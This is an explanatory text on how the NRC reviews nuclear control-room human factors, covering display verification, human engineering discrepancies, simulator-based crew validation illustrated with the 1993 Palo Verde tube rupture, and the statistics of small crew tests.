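The applicant bases the style guide's rules on general human factors guidance and its own tests, records the source of each rule, and illustrates the rules with pictures. If it submits an implementation plan for the interface, it must include the finished style guide, so the NRC can object to a rule before designers have applied it to every display.

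Reviewers have to judge the style guide as well as the displays that follow it, because a precise rule can still be wrong. The display that misled a Chinese operator in 2025, for example, would have complied with a rule that every open valve be marked with the letter "O".

### Three required features

The regulations that followed Three Mile Island require some specific features.

The safety parameter display system brings the most important readings together. The NRC requires it to cover at least five functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, keeping the reactor's cooling system intact, controlling radioactivity and maintaining the containment building. The applicant chooses the readings for each. Reactors cooled by gas or liquid metal may need a different list. The display should keep the crew aware of the whole plant while they concentrate on one fault. People in the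 on-site technical support centre get the same display, so they can advise the operators without first asking what the crew sees.

Another feature is direct indication of whether each relief and safety valve is open or closed. The signal comes from the valve itself, for example from a switch that the valve stem moves, and not from the command sent to the valve. This prevents a repeat of the misleading light at Three Mile Island.

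The control room must also show automatically when a safety system is bypassed or out of service. Maintenance staff sometimes disable these systems for tests, and a paper log is reliable only if people fill it in correctly. An automatic indication helps prevent a crew from running the reactor while relying on a system that someone forgot to restore. The NRC also wants operators to be able to confirm that the system has returned to service properly. According to the NRC's *Task I.D*, a history of its work on control rooms, guidance on these indications already existed. The agency's plan after the accident called for a study of whether plants that hadn't committed to that guidance needed the indications.

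### When the display is wrong

All three features depend on sensors and software that can fail. A frozen number on a screen looks the same as a steady one, and a faulty sensor can make operators think something is wrong with the plant when the only problem is the sensor.

Suppose two sensors measure the water level in a steam generator. One correctly reads 10%, while the other is stuck at 30%. A display that averages them shows 20%. If the procedure tells the crew to act below 12%, the crew will wait when it should act. A better display would show both readings and warn that they disagree.

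The applicant has to identify failures that could disrupt an important human action and work out how operators will notice each one, what backup they will use and how they will switch to it. For the critical safety functions, the control room also needs displays and manual controls that are independent of the normal digital system and use different technology. Otherwise, one software fault could disable both the automatic protection and the displays and controls operators would need to take over.

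The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (NUREG/CR-7264), published in December 2025, contains the research behind the agency's guidelines on this subject. The researchers reviewed standards, experiments, operating experience and failures of digital systems, and analysed how faults in a digital feedwater controller would affect operators. They then wrote guidelines and had them peer reviewed. The evidence is older than the publication date, since Brookhaven issued the first draft in 2010 and the NRC adopted the resulting guidelines in 2020. The agency released the full report partly to preserve a record of how it develops such guidance.

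### Testing ideas before the design is final

A trade-off evaluation is one of two kinds of test that applicants use to choose between designs. They compare the options on paper or with simple measurements. For example, to choose between a mouse and a touch screen, they might compare how long each action takes and how tired the user's arm becomes.

In a performance-based test, people use a prototype. Suppose an applicant has two designs for an alarm list and gives operators the same 20 faults with each. They notice 18 with design A and 16 with design B. If both faults missed with A had top-priority alarms and all four missed with B were trivial, the applicant should prefer B or improve A. The NRC asks applicants to state the purpose of each test, describe the participants, tasks and measures, and explain how the results affected the design, and a reviewer should be suspicious if a long series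 of tests changed nothing.

### The NRC's interface guidelines

Reviewers use NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, for the details of screens and switches. The NRC published Revision 4 (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026. It is 622 pages long and has 15 sections in four parts.

| Part | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Basic elements | Information displays, ways of interacting with a computer, and conventional gauges and controls |
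| Systems | Alarms, safety parameter displays, large panels, on-screen controls, computer-based procedures, automation and communication |
| Workstations and workplaces | Consoles, seating, room layout, lighting, temperature and noise |
| Support for the interface and for mental tasks | Maintaining digital systems, degraded conditions and integration of the whole interface |

The main change is the new Section 15, on integration. Most other sections each cover one kind of equipment, so a reviewer could approve the alarms, displays and procedures separately without considering how a crew would use them together. The new section covers how the interface as a whole helps the crew notice a problem, plan a response and work as a team. It also gathers the guidance on displays that the whole crew watches. O'Hara and colleagues made only minor updates to the sections on information displays, computer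 interaction, large panels, on-screen controls and communication.

Each guideline has a number, a title, a criterion and a reference to its source, and many have an explanation. The previous edition of the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020) illustrates the format with "Display Screen Partitioning for HSI Functions". Under this guideline, data, controls and messages should each appear in the same place on every screen. The explanation adds that formats should fit users' existing habits.

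In a guideline from an older edition, "Protection from Interrupts", the NRC wants the system to prevent data loss automatically when a user's next action would interrupt a series of entries or, if it can't, to warn the user. For example, if an operator who is halfway through entering new alarm limits switches to another screen to deal with an alarm, the unfinished entries shouldn't disappear without warning. A reviewer can check the first guideline from pictures of the screens, but needs working software to check this one thoroughly. Revision 4 still has a section on protecting data.

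The guidelines aren't binding. The NRC states that a criterion "is not a requirement", and reviewers can accept a design that departs from it.

### Procedures and training

Procedures and training come from the same analyses as the interface. In a document on the safety parameter display, the NRC called for designers to coordinate the display with emergency procedures and operator training. If a procedure tells operators to act when a level falls below 12%, the display must let them see when that happens, and they must have practised finding the reading.

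The applicant writes a guide for procedure writers, which serves much the same purpose as the style guide. Emergency procedures should be "symptom-based", meaning that operators start from readings such as falling pressure and don't have to diagnose the accident first. To check that people can carry out each procedure, staff walk through it on a simulator or in the plant where possible.

Trainers base their lessons on what trainees must be able to do afterwards. They teach basic skills, such as operating a control, before asking trainees to coordinate with a crew. They also cover failed displays and help experienced operators unlearn habits that don't suit the new plant. Utilities develop the training programmes.

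### Checking one display twice

A control room can contain thousands of displays and controls, so instead of verifying all of them, the applicant lists those that operators need in a chosen set of scenarios. It builds the later crew tests from the same scenarios. The list includes pictures and records what each item shows, how precisely and where. The applicant may leave an item out of both checks that follow if no scenario uses it.

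In task support verification, the applicant compares the list with the needs identified in the task analysis. It records a human engineering discrepancy (HED) if something is missing, doesn't match the need or serves no task. Here is the result for an invented display that covers four steam generators:

| Task need | What the display provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Water level to the nearest 1% | Level to the nearest 5% | HED: not precise enough |
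| Radiation reading for each steam line | Reading and recent trend | Acceptable |
| Actual position of each isolation valve | OPEN or CLOSED, according to the last command sent | HED: actual position missing |
| Feedwater flow to each steam generator | Flow in the right units | Acceptable |
| None | Temperature of the turbine oil | HED if no task needs it |

Comparing the level reading with the procedure shows that the reading is too imprecise. A displayed value of 10% could mean anything from 7.5% to 12.5%, so operators can't tell whether the level has fallen below 12%. The valve indication repeats the fault at Three Mile Island. The analyst will catch this fault only if the list records where the signal comes from, because the words on the screen look correct.

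Unneeded items clutter a display and can lead operators to the wrong reading. Before removing an item that seems unneeded, such as the oil temperature, the applicant has to check whether the task analysis missed a task that uses it. The search for unneeded items can therefore reveal a gap in the task analysis, which the rest of the check can't do.

In HFE design verification, the applicant checks the same display against its own style guide or, if it has none, against the relevant parts of NUREG-0700.

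| Rule | What the display does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 alarms are red | Three of the four radiation alarms are red and one is orange | HED |
| Alarms appear at the top of the screen | They appear at the bottom | HED |
| OPEN or CLOSED appears beside every valve symbol | All the symbols have one of these words | Acceptable |
| Every reading has its units beside it | All of them do | Acceptable |

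The NRC counts a display as discrepant if any part of it doesn't comply. For example, if a display has four serious alarms that should all be red and one is orange, the whole display is discrepant, because an operator who has learned that serious alarms are red may overlook the orange one. This rule also means reviewers don't have to argue about whether 75% compliance is good enough. The applicant decides later how much each discrepancy matters.

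The valve indication passes this check even though it could give operators false information. The turbine oil temperature would also pass if it had the right units. The radiation alarms fail because of their position and one wrong colour, even if they provide all the information the task requires. An applicant that did only one of the checks would miss some of these faults.

When a plant replaces equipment in stages, the applicant also checks any temporary arrangement that operators will use while the plant is running. The applicant looks for disconnected gauges left on the panel, which could distract people or block the view of working ones.

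### Deciding what to fix

The two checks have produced five possible HEDs. The applicant first considers each one separately, looking at the task it affects, the importance of the plant system and its role in the accident analyses and risk model. How firmly the NRC expects a correction depends on the possible consequences:

| Possible effect of the discrepancy | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
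| It could reduce the plant's safety margin below an acceptable level | Correct it |
| It could affect safety less severely | Correct it, or justify leaving it |
| It could harm plant performance, equipment or the efficiency of the staff | Correct it |
| Analysis shows that it is acceptable in the finished design | Leave it and record why |

A discrepancy goes in the top row if it breaches the plant's operating limits or fails a pass/fail measure in a crew test. The false valve indication could belong there too, because operators might believe they had isolated a leaking steam generator while its valve was still open. To place it, the applicant would need to work out how much radioactive steam could escape before the operators noticed.

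The applicant then considers the HEDs together. The orange alarm and the alarms at the bottom of the screen might each be tolerable alone, but together they give one steam generator an alarm that is the wrong colour and in an unexpected place. If that steam generator is the one leaking, the crew may take longer to find it. This step matters because an applicant under pressure to finish can often make a plausible case for leaving any one discrepancy alone.

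A discrepancy may also be a sign of a wider fault. For example, the designer of this display may have used an old version of the style guide. The applicant should then examine that designer's other displays, including those outside the original set of scenarios, because correcting orange to red on this screen alone may leave the same mistake on 20 others.

After fixing a discrepancy, the applicant normally repeats the check that found it. It reruns task support verification for the new valve indication and design verification for the alarms. It also has to check that the corrections haven't created new problems. Moving the alarms to the top might push the radiation trends off the screen. If several corrections change the display substantially, a test with operators may be better than another comparison with the rules.

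### Does following the guidelines help operators?

Guidelines are useful in practice because they draw on research and earlier designs, and a reviewer can apply them long before a simulator exists. They also help reviewers catch mistakes that a crew test might miss, since a test uses only a few crews and an unusually alert operator may cope with a confusing screen.

There is less evidence that operators perform better with displays that have fewer discrepancies. *Overview of Displays for nuclear control rooms*, a study of displays that summarise the state of a plant, found that its results agreed with the main industry standards and guidelines. But it avoids calling the designs "best practices" because of weaknesses in its methods. Agreement with the guidelines also doesn't show how much worse operators would perform with a display that broke them.

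The crew experiments described earlier provide indirect evidence that other things can matter more than colours, labels and layout. Every crew with a false relief-valve indicator failed, and no crew with a correct one did. A check of colours, labels and layout could have given the indicator the same result in both cases. The experiments varied whether the reading was correct, not how well the display was designed, so they can't show that good design is unimportant.

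Guidelines can also conflict with each other or have side effects. Morrow and Hughes Green, two NRC human factors specialists, list acting on the wrong reactor as one of the errors that digital control rooms can introduce (*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, 2026). In a plant with 12 small reactors, using the same screen layout for each would make the displays consistent and easy to learn, but it might also make an operator more likely to shut a valve on reactor 7 when the fault is on reactor 8.

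Morrow and Hughes Green say up-to-date guidelines help make licensing reviews consistent and predictable. They look to tests with people in realistic scenarios for evidence that operators can do the job. This division seems right, because a discrepancy with the guidelines is a good reason to investigate a display, but full compliance is weak evidence that a crew will use it well.

Applicants could help settle the question with records they already have to keep. After a crew test, an applicant could compare the displays where operators made errors with its list of discrepancies, including those it chose not to correct. If most of the errors occurred on displays that had passed both checks, the NRC would know that its guidelines were missing something.

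## Testing full crews on a simulator

In integrated system validation (ISV), crews use the finished displays, procedures and staffing plan together on a simulator, whereas the checks described so far compare the interface with documents. The applicant first resolves the significant discrepancies (HEDs) from those checks so that crews don't spend the test struggling with known faults.

If the applicant submits an implementation plan, it must include the detailed scenarios, the measures and the criteria for passing. The NRC won't accept a plan that only explains how the applicant will develop these later. The applicant also states what it wants to establish, such as that the minimum crew can cope, that operators can perform the important human actions as the risk assessment assumes, or that finding the right screen doesn't distract them from running the plant.

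### Choosing the conditions

No applicant can test every event, so it takes a sample along three dimensions.

| Dimension | What the sample includes |
|---|---|
| Plant conditions | Start-up, shutdown and changes in power; failed sensors, controllers and displays; a common cause failure of the digital controls during an accident; a range of accidents, including some beyond those in the design basis; shutting down from outside the control room |
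| Personnel tasks | Every important human action; tasks that caused trouble at earlier plants; starting safety systems by hand; supervising automation; tasks that procedures cover well and tasks that they don't; working with field staff and the emergency centres |
| Situational factors | High workload, sudden changes in workload, fatigue, poor lighting, heat and noise; situations that provoke errors |

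One scenario can cover many of the items in the table. If a minimum crew on a night shift loses its alarm display just before a pump fails, the scenario covers an interface failure, a plant fault, fatigue and a sudden rise in workload. A simple way to check the sample is to draw a grid with the scenarios as rows and the items as columns, and look for empty columns, which mark items that no scenario covers.

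The applicant provokes errors to find out whether the design tolerates them and helps people recover. *Integrated System Validation*, the 1997 report by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues on which the NRC based its method, describes several kinds. In a "capture error", a new situation looks like a familiar one and the operator makes the familiar response. This is a particular risk when a plant replaces its controls, because old habits may no longer be right. In a "mode error", the crew thinks equipment is in one mode when it is in another. To test for this, the applicant could leave a feedwater controller in manual before the crew takes over and see whether they notice before relying on it.

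### Avoiding textbook scenarios

The NRC tells applicants not to let the sample be dominated by scenarios that they expect to go well, that are easy to run on the simulator, or that involve familiar faults that the procedures handle well. An accident in Arizona illustrates the problem with such a sample.

On 14 March 1993 a tube broke in a steam generator at Palo Verde Unit 2, and reactor water began leaking into the steam system at about 250 gallons (950 litres) a minute. A radiation alarm on the steam line sounded at once, and most of the operators concluded early on that a tube had probably ruptured. The alarm cleared about a minute after they shut the reactor down. NRC investigators thought it had probably been responding to radioactive nitrogen, which the reactor stops producing when it shuts down. An automatic safety signal had isolated the water line that fed two other radiation monitors,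 and another monitor had an electronic fault.

The operators then followed a diagnostic chart that required them to check whether certain radiation alarms were on at that moment. None were, so the chart led them to the wrong procedure. They tried again and got the same result. They moved to a general recovery procedure, which kept the core safe but didn't allow them to change their response when radiation alarms sounded later. They isolated the steam generator 2 hours and 53 minutes after the tube broke, partly because managers decided to change shifts first. The accident didn't threaten public health.

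In a textbook tube rupture, the radiation alarms stay on and the chart leads crews to the right procedure, so an applicant could test any number of crews on that scenario without discovering the flaw in the chart.

### The test team

Members of the validation team must never have worked on the design, although they can work for the same company as the designers. Someone who spent three years on a display may blame a crew for having trouble with it. O'Hara and colleagues also wanted the team to include people who know how to design tests, measure performance and analyse data.

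A team from the same company may still feel pressure to report a passing result. The NRC requires someone other than the original analysts to check the data analysis, and its staff may watch the trials.

### Seven kinds of fidelity

The simulator has to match the design in seven ways, and the applicant must check all of them before the test.

| Kind of fidelity | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Interface completeness | Every display, control and procedure is present, including those that no scenario needs |
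| Interface physical fidelity | Appearance, layout and distances |
| Interface functional fidelity | Every function and operating mode works |
| Environmental fidelity | Lighting, noise, temperature and humidity |
| Data completeness | The readings cover all the plant systems that the crew monitors and controls |
| Data content | The values come from an accurate model of this particular plant |
| Data dynamics | Readings and controls respond with the same delays as in the plant |

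Completeness matters because operators in a real control room have to find the right display among many. If the simulator includes only the displays that a scenario needs, the test can't show whether operators would lose time searching or pick the wrong one. O'Hara and colleagues add that a full set of data may slow the computers, which a partial simulator wouldn't reveal.

Palo Verde's training simulator had a problem with data dynamics. Its radiation alarms sounded within two or three minutes of a tube rupture. The plant's owner later calculated that one of the real monitors, on the condenser exhaust, would have taken about 20 minutes to alarm even if it had been working. Even if the simulator had reproduced every panel exactly, crews could have passed a validation test on it by relying on an alarm that would come much later in the plant.

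Some actions take place outside the control room. For an important action at a complex panel where timing matters, such as the remote shutdown station, the applicant should consider using a simulator or mock-up. For a simple action such as turning a key switch, the applicant can estimate the time from an analysis and build the delay into the scenario. The estimate should include the time to walk there, put on protective clothing and unlock the panel.

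### Simulator standards in 2026

The NRC accepts a simulator that complies with the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2009) as meeting all seven criteria. A new edition replaced it as a national standard in October 2019, but Revision 3 of NUREG-0711 still cites the 2009 edition.

The agency is now updating its separate guidance on simulators for operator licensing. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), published in April 2026 and open for comment until 15 May, endorses the newer edition. Compliance would generally be voluntary.

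The American Nuclear Society (2019) extended the standard to newly built reactors. It also removed the fixed lists of malfunctions and transients, because many entries didn't apply to new designs and a separate list for each type of reactor would have been unwieldy. Simulator owners now choose which malfunctions to include based on the plant's design and training needs. An applicant planning a validation therefore has to confirm that the simulator can produce every failure in the applicant's sample. O'Hara and colleagues had advised this in 1997, when the standard still had a list.

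Both the standard and the draft guide cover operator training and licensing, so complying with them doesn't show that a simulator is good enough for validation. The committee that wrote the standard considered covering very long scenarios and emergency drills but left them out. It encourages people to use the standard for other purposes. O'Hara and colleagues thought validation might need greater fidelity than training, and wanted applicants to justify any difference between the simulator and the real control room.

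### The crews and their training

The participants should resemble the people who will run the plant, so they should be licensed operators rather than engineers or instructors. As a group, they should reflect the range of experience, skill, age and qualifications among future operators. The applicant tests crews of minimum, normal and maximum size.

For these tests, the NRC rules out members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they are good. O'Hara and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research that highly experienced and motivated operators "tend to perform well with almost any reasonable system". Volunteers may also be unrepresentative.

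These rules are hard to follow for a new design, because few people know how to operate it and many of them will have helped to evaluate it. NuScale, for example, tested its three-person crews using operators who had taken part in an earlier test. A reviewer who allows this should ask what the participants learned from the earlier test.

The NRC doesn't specify how many crews to test, and O'Hara and colleagues leave the number to judgement. An applicant needs more crews if operators' performance varies widely and has a strong effect on the plant, and fewer if the plant is so automated that they have little influence on it.

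Before the test, participants receive much the same training as real operators and train until their performance levels off. A crew that takes 14, 10, 8 and 8 minutes to deal with four practice faults of similar difficulty has probably levelled off. If its times were 14, 12, 10 and 8 minutes, it would still be learning, and a poor test result might come from inexperience instead of the design. The crew can practise tube ruptures, as any operator would, but it must not rehearse the combination of failures in the test.

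### The order of the runs and the pilot

Crews get better as they become used to the test and worse as they tire. If every crew does the hardest scenario last, the testers can't separate its difficulty from these effects. With hundreds of crews, they could assign the order at random, but with only a few, they have to balance it deliberately. O'Hara and colleagues suggest a "Latin square". Here is one for three crews and three scenarios:

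| Crew | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
| B | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 1 |
| C | Scenario 3 | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |

Every crew does every scenario, and each scenario comes first once, second once and third once. Two of the crews do scenario 2 straight after scenario 1, so the order isn't perfectly balanced. If scenario 1 contains a clue to scenario 2, the team should change one of those scenarios.

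The team then writes a procedure for each run that covers the briefing, what data to collect and when, and what to do if the simulator breaks down. The procedure also includes a script for the testers who play people outside the control room, with answers to the questions a crew is likely to ask.

A pilot run before the validation may reveal problems with the test, such as an ambiguous question, a camera that doesn't capture the main screen or a script with no answer to an obvious question. Participants in the pilot can't take part in the validation. In 1997 O'Hara and colleagues would have allowed an exception if the applicant had no alternative and used different scenarios, but Revision 3 doesn't include it.

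### Biases and defences

The NRC warns that testers' expectations can affect the results, and describes four ways in which participants can bias them.

| Bias | Possible example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Testers give hints | A tester playing a technician sounds surprised that the crew hasn't asked about a valve | Script the replies, and train testers to recognise how they can influence a crew |
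| Testers score generously | An observer who expects the design to work overlooks a hesitation | Use an independent team, fixed criteria and the simulator's own records |
| Participants want a certain result | An operator who likes the new control room plays down its problems | Exclude designers and earlier evaluators, and compare what people report with what they did |
| Participants try to please the testers | An operator rates a hard task as easy | Give every crew the same neutral briefing, and keep individual answers confidential |
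| Participants guess how results should vary | An operator reports more fatigue in a night scenario because that seems to be expected | Don't reveal the purpose of each scenario |
| Participants try harder than usual | A crew checks every reading twice because people are watching | Record unobtrusively, and make the runs long enough for the crew to settle into a routine |

O'Hara and colleagues recommended a double-blind procedure where possible, so that neither the participants nor the testers know what result to expect. This is difficult in a simulator because someone has to trigger the fault. But the people who score the recordings don't need to know the time limit.

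Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to break. O'Hara and colleagues describe an alarm study that addressed this with scenarios of about four hours. The operators brought a turbine up to 92% power, and nothing went wrong for the first two hours. They rated the realism quite highly. The report also recommends including some runs with no failures. Both methods take up expensive simulator time, so an applicant will probably use them for only part of the test.

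### What to measure

The NRC wants six types of measure.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plant performance | Whether functions, systems and equipment stay within limits | Water level in the reactor |
| Primary tasks | The work of running the plant | Time taken to start a backup pump |
| Secondary tasks | The work of using the interface | Number of screens opened to find a reading |
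| Situation awareness | Whether the crew's understanding matches the real state of the plant | Answers to questions about current readings |
| Workload | The mental and physical demands on the crew | Ratings on the NASA Task Load Index |
| Physical factors | Whether people can see, reach and operate things | Whether an operator can read an alarm from their seat |

Before the test, the applicant designates each measure as either pass/fail, to determine whether the design is validated, or diagnostic, to help explain what happened. Measures of the plant and the primary tasks suit pass/fail because they are most directly related to safety. The others are usually more useful as diagnostic measures, since a crew can have a high workload and still do everything right.

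Palo Verde shows why a test needs several types of measure. Most of the operators had the right idea early on, so a test of situation awareness alone might have given a good result. The time the crew took to isolate the steam generator would have revealed a serious problem, but testers would have had to follow the crew's decisions through the chart to find its cause.

For primary tasks, the testers list in advance what the crew has to do. Anything on the list that the crew leaves out is an error of omission. The testers also record everything the crew does, because an error of commission, such as shutting the wrong valve, won't be on the list.

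Situation awareness is harder to measure because nobody can observe it directly. O'Hara and colleagues consider three methods. Testers can infer it from performance, but a crew may do badly for other reasons. They can ask operators to rate their own awareness, but operators don't know what they missed, and their ratings may depend on how the scenario ended. The third method, which O'Hara and colleagues prefer, is to pause the simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask the operators what the plant is doing. The pauses can interrupt the crew's thinking and the questions can hint at what matters, so testers keep the pauses short and mix in irrelevant questions. Researchers have used this method successfully with nuclear operators.

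To measure workload, testers can ask operators to rate their mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance on the NASA Task Load Index. They can also ask operators for routine readings "when you have time" and measure how long the operators take to respond. A long delay suggests that the operators have little attention to spare, but the requests themselves add to the workload.

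A measure must also be able to detect a difference. In the Idaho automation experiment described earlier, awareness scores were very close to the maximum, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a loss of awareness. If two measures of the same thing, such as a questionnaire and an observer's rating, disagree, the applicant has to find out why.

### Four bases for a criterion

Each measure needs a criterion for acceptable performance, and the applicant has to explain where it came from. The NRC recognises four bases.

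| Basis | What the applicant compares the result with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A limit from an engineering analysis | The crew must act before a tank empties in 30 minutes |
| Benchmark | One existing system that is considered acceptable | Crews must find a fault as quickly as in the old control room |
| Norm | Results from many earlier systems | Workload must be within the usual range for control rooms |
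| Expert judgement | A standard set by specialists | Crew communication must score at least 4 out of 5 |

A requirement is the best basis for a pass/fail measure because it depends on how the plant behaves. A benchmark depends on the quality of the system it came from, and the old control room may have been slow too. Criteria based on expert judgement are the easiest to adjust when the results are disappointing, so fixing them before anyone sees the data is especially important.

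### A worked scenario

This invented scenario combines a tube rupture with failed radiation monitors. The NRC cites this combination as an example of a situation that procedures may not fully cover. Without radiation readings, the crew must work out the cause from small changes in pressure and water level that could have other explanations.

The plant has four steam generators, A to D. As in the earlier timing example, a relief valve will open 40 minutes after the rupture unless the crew isolates the damaged generator.

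| Initial condition | Specification |
|---|---|
| Plant | Full power, with normal water levels in all four steam generators |
| Recent history | A relief valve on the pressuriser has leaked slightly for a week, and the crew knows this |
| Hidden fault | A failed data link has frozen the steam system's radiation readings at their normal values |
| Crew | The legal minimum of two senior operators and two operators |
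| Surroundings | Night shift, with normal lighting and noise |
| Procedures | The plant's complete set |
| People outside the room | Testers play a field operator, a chemistry technician and a manager, using a script |

The leaking relief valve gives the crew a plausible but wrong explanation for falling pressure. The operators at Palo Verde had to consider the same explanation, because one of their relief valves had been leaking before the accident.

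| When | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | The crew takes over and begins a routine pump test |
| 60 minutes later | A tube breaks in steam generator C, and the clock starts |
| When reactor pressure reaches the safety limit | The reactor shuts down and emergency cooling starts, unless the crew has already done this |
| 20 minutes after the crew asks for water samples | The technician reports that only the sample from C is radioactive |
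| 10 minutes after the crew sends someone to close a valve by hand | The field operator reports that it is closed |
| 40 minutes after the tube breaks | The relief valve on C opens, if the crew hasn't isolated C |

The design has to meet three pass/fail criteria, all based on requirements:

- The crew isolates C within 35 minutes of the rupture.
- The water in the reactor's cooling system stays below its boiling point.
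- At least one undamaged steam generator continues to remove heat.

The first limit is 35 minutes instead of 40 because the NRC wants a margin for real crews, whose performance may vary more than that of the test crews.

The diagnostic measures also have criteria:

| Diagnostic measure | Criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the crew identifies C as the source of the leak | 15 minutes | Benchmark: the average in the old control room with the same faults |
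| Screens opened to compare all four water levels | No more than 3 | Expert judgement |
| Correct answers about the plant during a pause | At least 80% | Expert judgement |
| Average workload rating | No more than 60 out of 100 | Norm: the usual range in earlier control rooms |
| Both operators can read the water levels from their seats | Yes | Requirement |

The testers pause the simulator only after the crew has isolated C. An earlier pause would give the operators extra time to think, and asking about C then might give away the answer.

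The run ends when the crew has isolated C and lowered the reactor's pressure to match C's, or 90 minutes after the rupture, whichever comes first. If the crew misses the 35-minute limit, the run continues so the testers can see whether and how the crew recovers. If the simulator fails, the testers stop the run and record why.

### From a failed criterion to a corrected design

Suppose four crews run the scenario. The applicant earlier estimated that a crew with working radiation monitors would take 20 minutes to isolate the steam generator.

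| Crew | Minutes until it identified C | Minutes until it isolated C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 23 | Pass |
| 2 | 16 | 27 | Pass |
| 3 | 20 | 31 | Pass |
| 4 | 28 | 38 | Fail |

All four crews meet the other two pass/fail criteria. But if the test plan says that every crew must isolate C within 35 minutes, crew 4 still fails, even though the average time was about 30 minutes and crew 4 finished before the relief valve opened. This is why the NRC asks applicants to explain how they will combine results from different runs and what counts as success.

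The team records the failure as an HED. Because it comes from a pass/fail measure, the applicant must resolve it before the design is accepted. Missing a diagnostic criterion, such as the workload limit, would also create an HED, but the applicant might be able to justify not correcting it.

The diagnostic measures help explain crew 4's delay. The crew opened nine screens to compare the four water levels, because each steam generator had its own set of screens. The operators first blamed the leaking relief valve, asked for water samples after 7 minutes and waited for the results. Once they knew the source of the leak, they isolated steam generator C as quickly as crew 1. The whole delay was in the diagnosis, so a better valve control wouldn't have helped.

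Crew 4's result matters even if the crew was slow, because the applicant chose the crews to represent future operators, some of whom will be slow. Two of the other crews also missed the 15-minute benchmark. The applicant decides to show all four water levels and feedwater flows on one screen, and to add a warning when radiation readings freeze. It also changes the procedure so that operators don't rule out a tube rupture just because no radiation alarm is on. The owner of Palo Verde made a similar change after the accident there, and its chart now takes account of recent alarms and rising readings.

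The team then repeats the scenario with new crews, because the first four crews already know the answer. If any new crew takes longer than 35 minutes, the human engineering discrepancy (HED) stays open.

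## How much a passed crew test proves

If the new crews all isolate steam generator C in time, the applicant knows that a few crews coped with one scenario on a simulator. The NRC needs to know whether other crews will cope with other accidents in a real plant, which may not have been built yet.

O'Hara and colleagues set out what must be true before anyone can infer from a passed crew test that a design will work in the real plant. They start from the premise that "[l]ogically, a design can never truly be validated." Like a scientific theory, a design can withstand attempts to show that it is inadequate, but it cannot be proved adequate. Outside normal operation, there are also usually no plant data to check the prediction against.

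The NRC could mistakenly accept a design that will fail in practice or reject one that would have worked. To guard against the first mistake, O'Hara and colleagues start by assuming that performance is unacceptable, and the applicant has to provide enough evidence to overturn that assumption. If the NRC assumed a design was acceptable until a test showed otherwise, applicants would benefit from small, careless tests, because these rarely show anything clearly.

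### Four kinds of validity

O'Hara and colleagues adapted their framework from earlier work on how scientists draw conclusions from experiments. They argue that a test supports a prediction about the real plant only if it has four kinds of validity.

"System representation validity" means that the simulator, interface, crews and scenarios are like those of the real plant. The simulator has to copy the plant model and the interface accurately because they don't vary, but operators and accidents do, so the applicant needs a good sample of both. A test limited to the accidents the plant was designed to withstand would lack this validity. A sound test might also lose it if the plant later hires operators with different qualifications.

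The measures and criteria also have to reflect what matters for safety, a requirement called "performance representation validity". Plant readings alone may not be enough, because skilled operators can make up for a poor design. A crew might keep every temperature within limits while working so hard that one more fault would overwhelm it. A wrong criterion is just as harmful. In the invented tube-rupture scenario, crews had 35 minutes because engineers had calculated that a relief valve would open after 40. If the valve actually opened after 30 minutes, a crew that took 33 would pass the test but act too late.

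"Test design validity" concerns how the team runs the test. If the team gives the hard scenarios to experienced crews and the easy ones to beginners, and everyone passes, the test doesn't show whether beginners can handle a hard scenario. If the team reverses the assignments and the beginners fail, it can't tell whether the scenario or the beginners' inexperience was the cause.

Finally, "statistical conclusion validity" means that the results justify a conclusion about crews and runs beyond those observed. Performance varies between crews, and between runs by the same crew under similar conditions, so a pass may be partly due to luck.

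Strength in one of these areas can't make up for failure in another. An applicant who tested a thousand crews on a faulty plant model would get precise results, but they would describe a plant that differs from the real one.

### What zero failures can show

The statistical part is the easiest to put into numbers. Let p be the share of crews that would fail a scenario. If the crews are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

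(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With three crews and no failures, p is 0.63, which means that the test can rule out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of how many crews would fail. The last column of the table shows how easily a test could miss a smaller problem.

| Crews, all of which pass | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of this result if 10% of crews would fail |
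|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 81% |
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 8 | 31% | 43% |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | Just under 1% | Almost zero |

A plant with five shift crews would need crews from about eleven other similar plants to reach 59. It would need crews from about 60 plants to support an error rate below 1%, and a new design doesn't have operators at other plants to draw on in either case.

Repeating a scenario with the same crews doesn't help, because they already know the answer, and pooling runs from different scenarios helps less than it seems to. If three crews each pass 12 scenarios, the applicant has 36 successful runs, and the formula gives an upper bound of 8% on the failure rate. But runs by the same crew aren't independent, and the 8% would apply to the average over the 12 scenarios, so crews could still fail one of them much more often.

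Risk analysts often assume error probabilities of 0.01 or lower for important human actions. A crew test of realistic size can show that people are able to perform such an action, but it can't confirm that they will fail that rarely.

### How the NRC makes up for small samples

The NRC has safeguards against different weaknesses in crew tests. It asks applicants for demanding scenarios, a margin of error and several measures that agree, and it also relies on the earlier elements of the review.

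A small test is more likely to reveal a weakness if its scenarios are demanding. In the Halden experiments described earlier, half the crews failed the complicated version of the tube rupture. At that failure rate, three crews would all pass only one time in eight. If only one crew in ten would fail a scenario, three crews would probably all pass and the weakness would go undetected. Passing a hard scenario also gives some reason to expect success in easier ones, provided they involve the same kind of difficulty.

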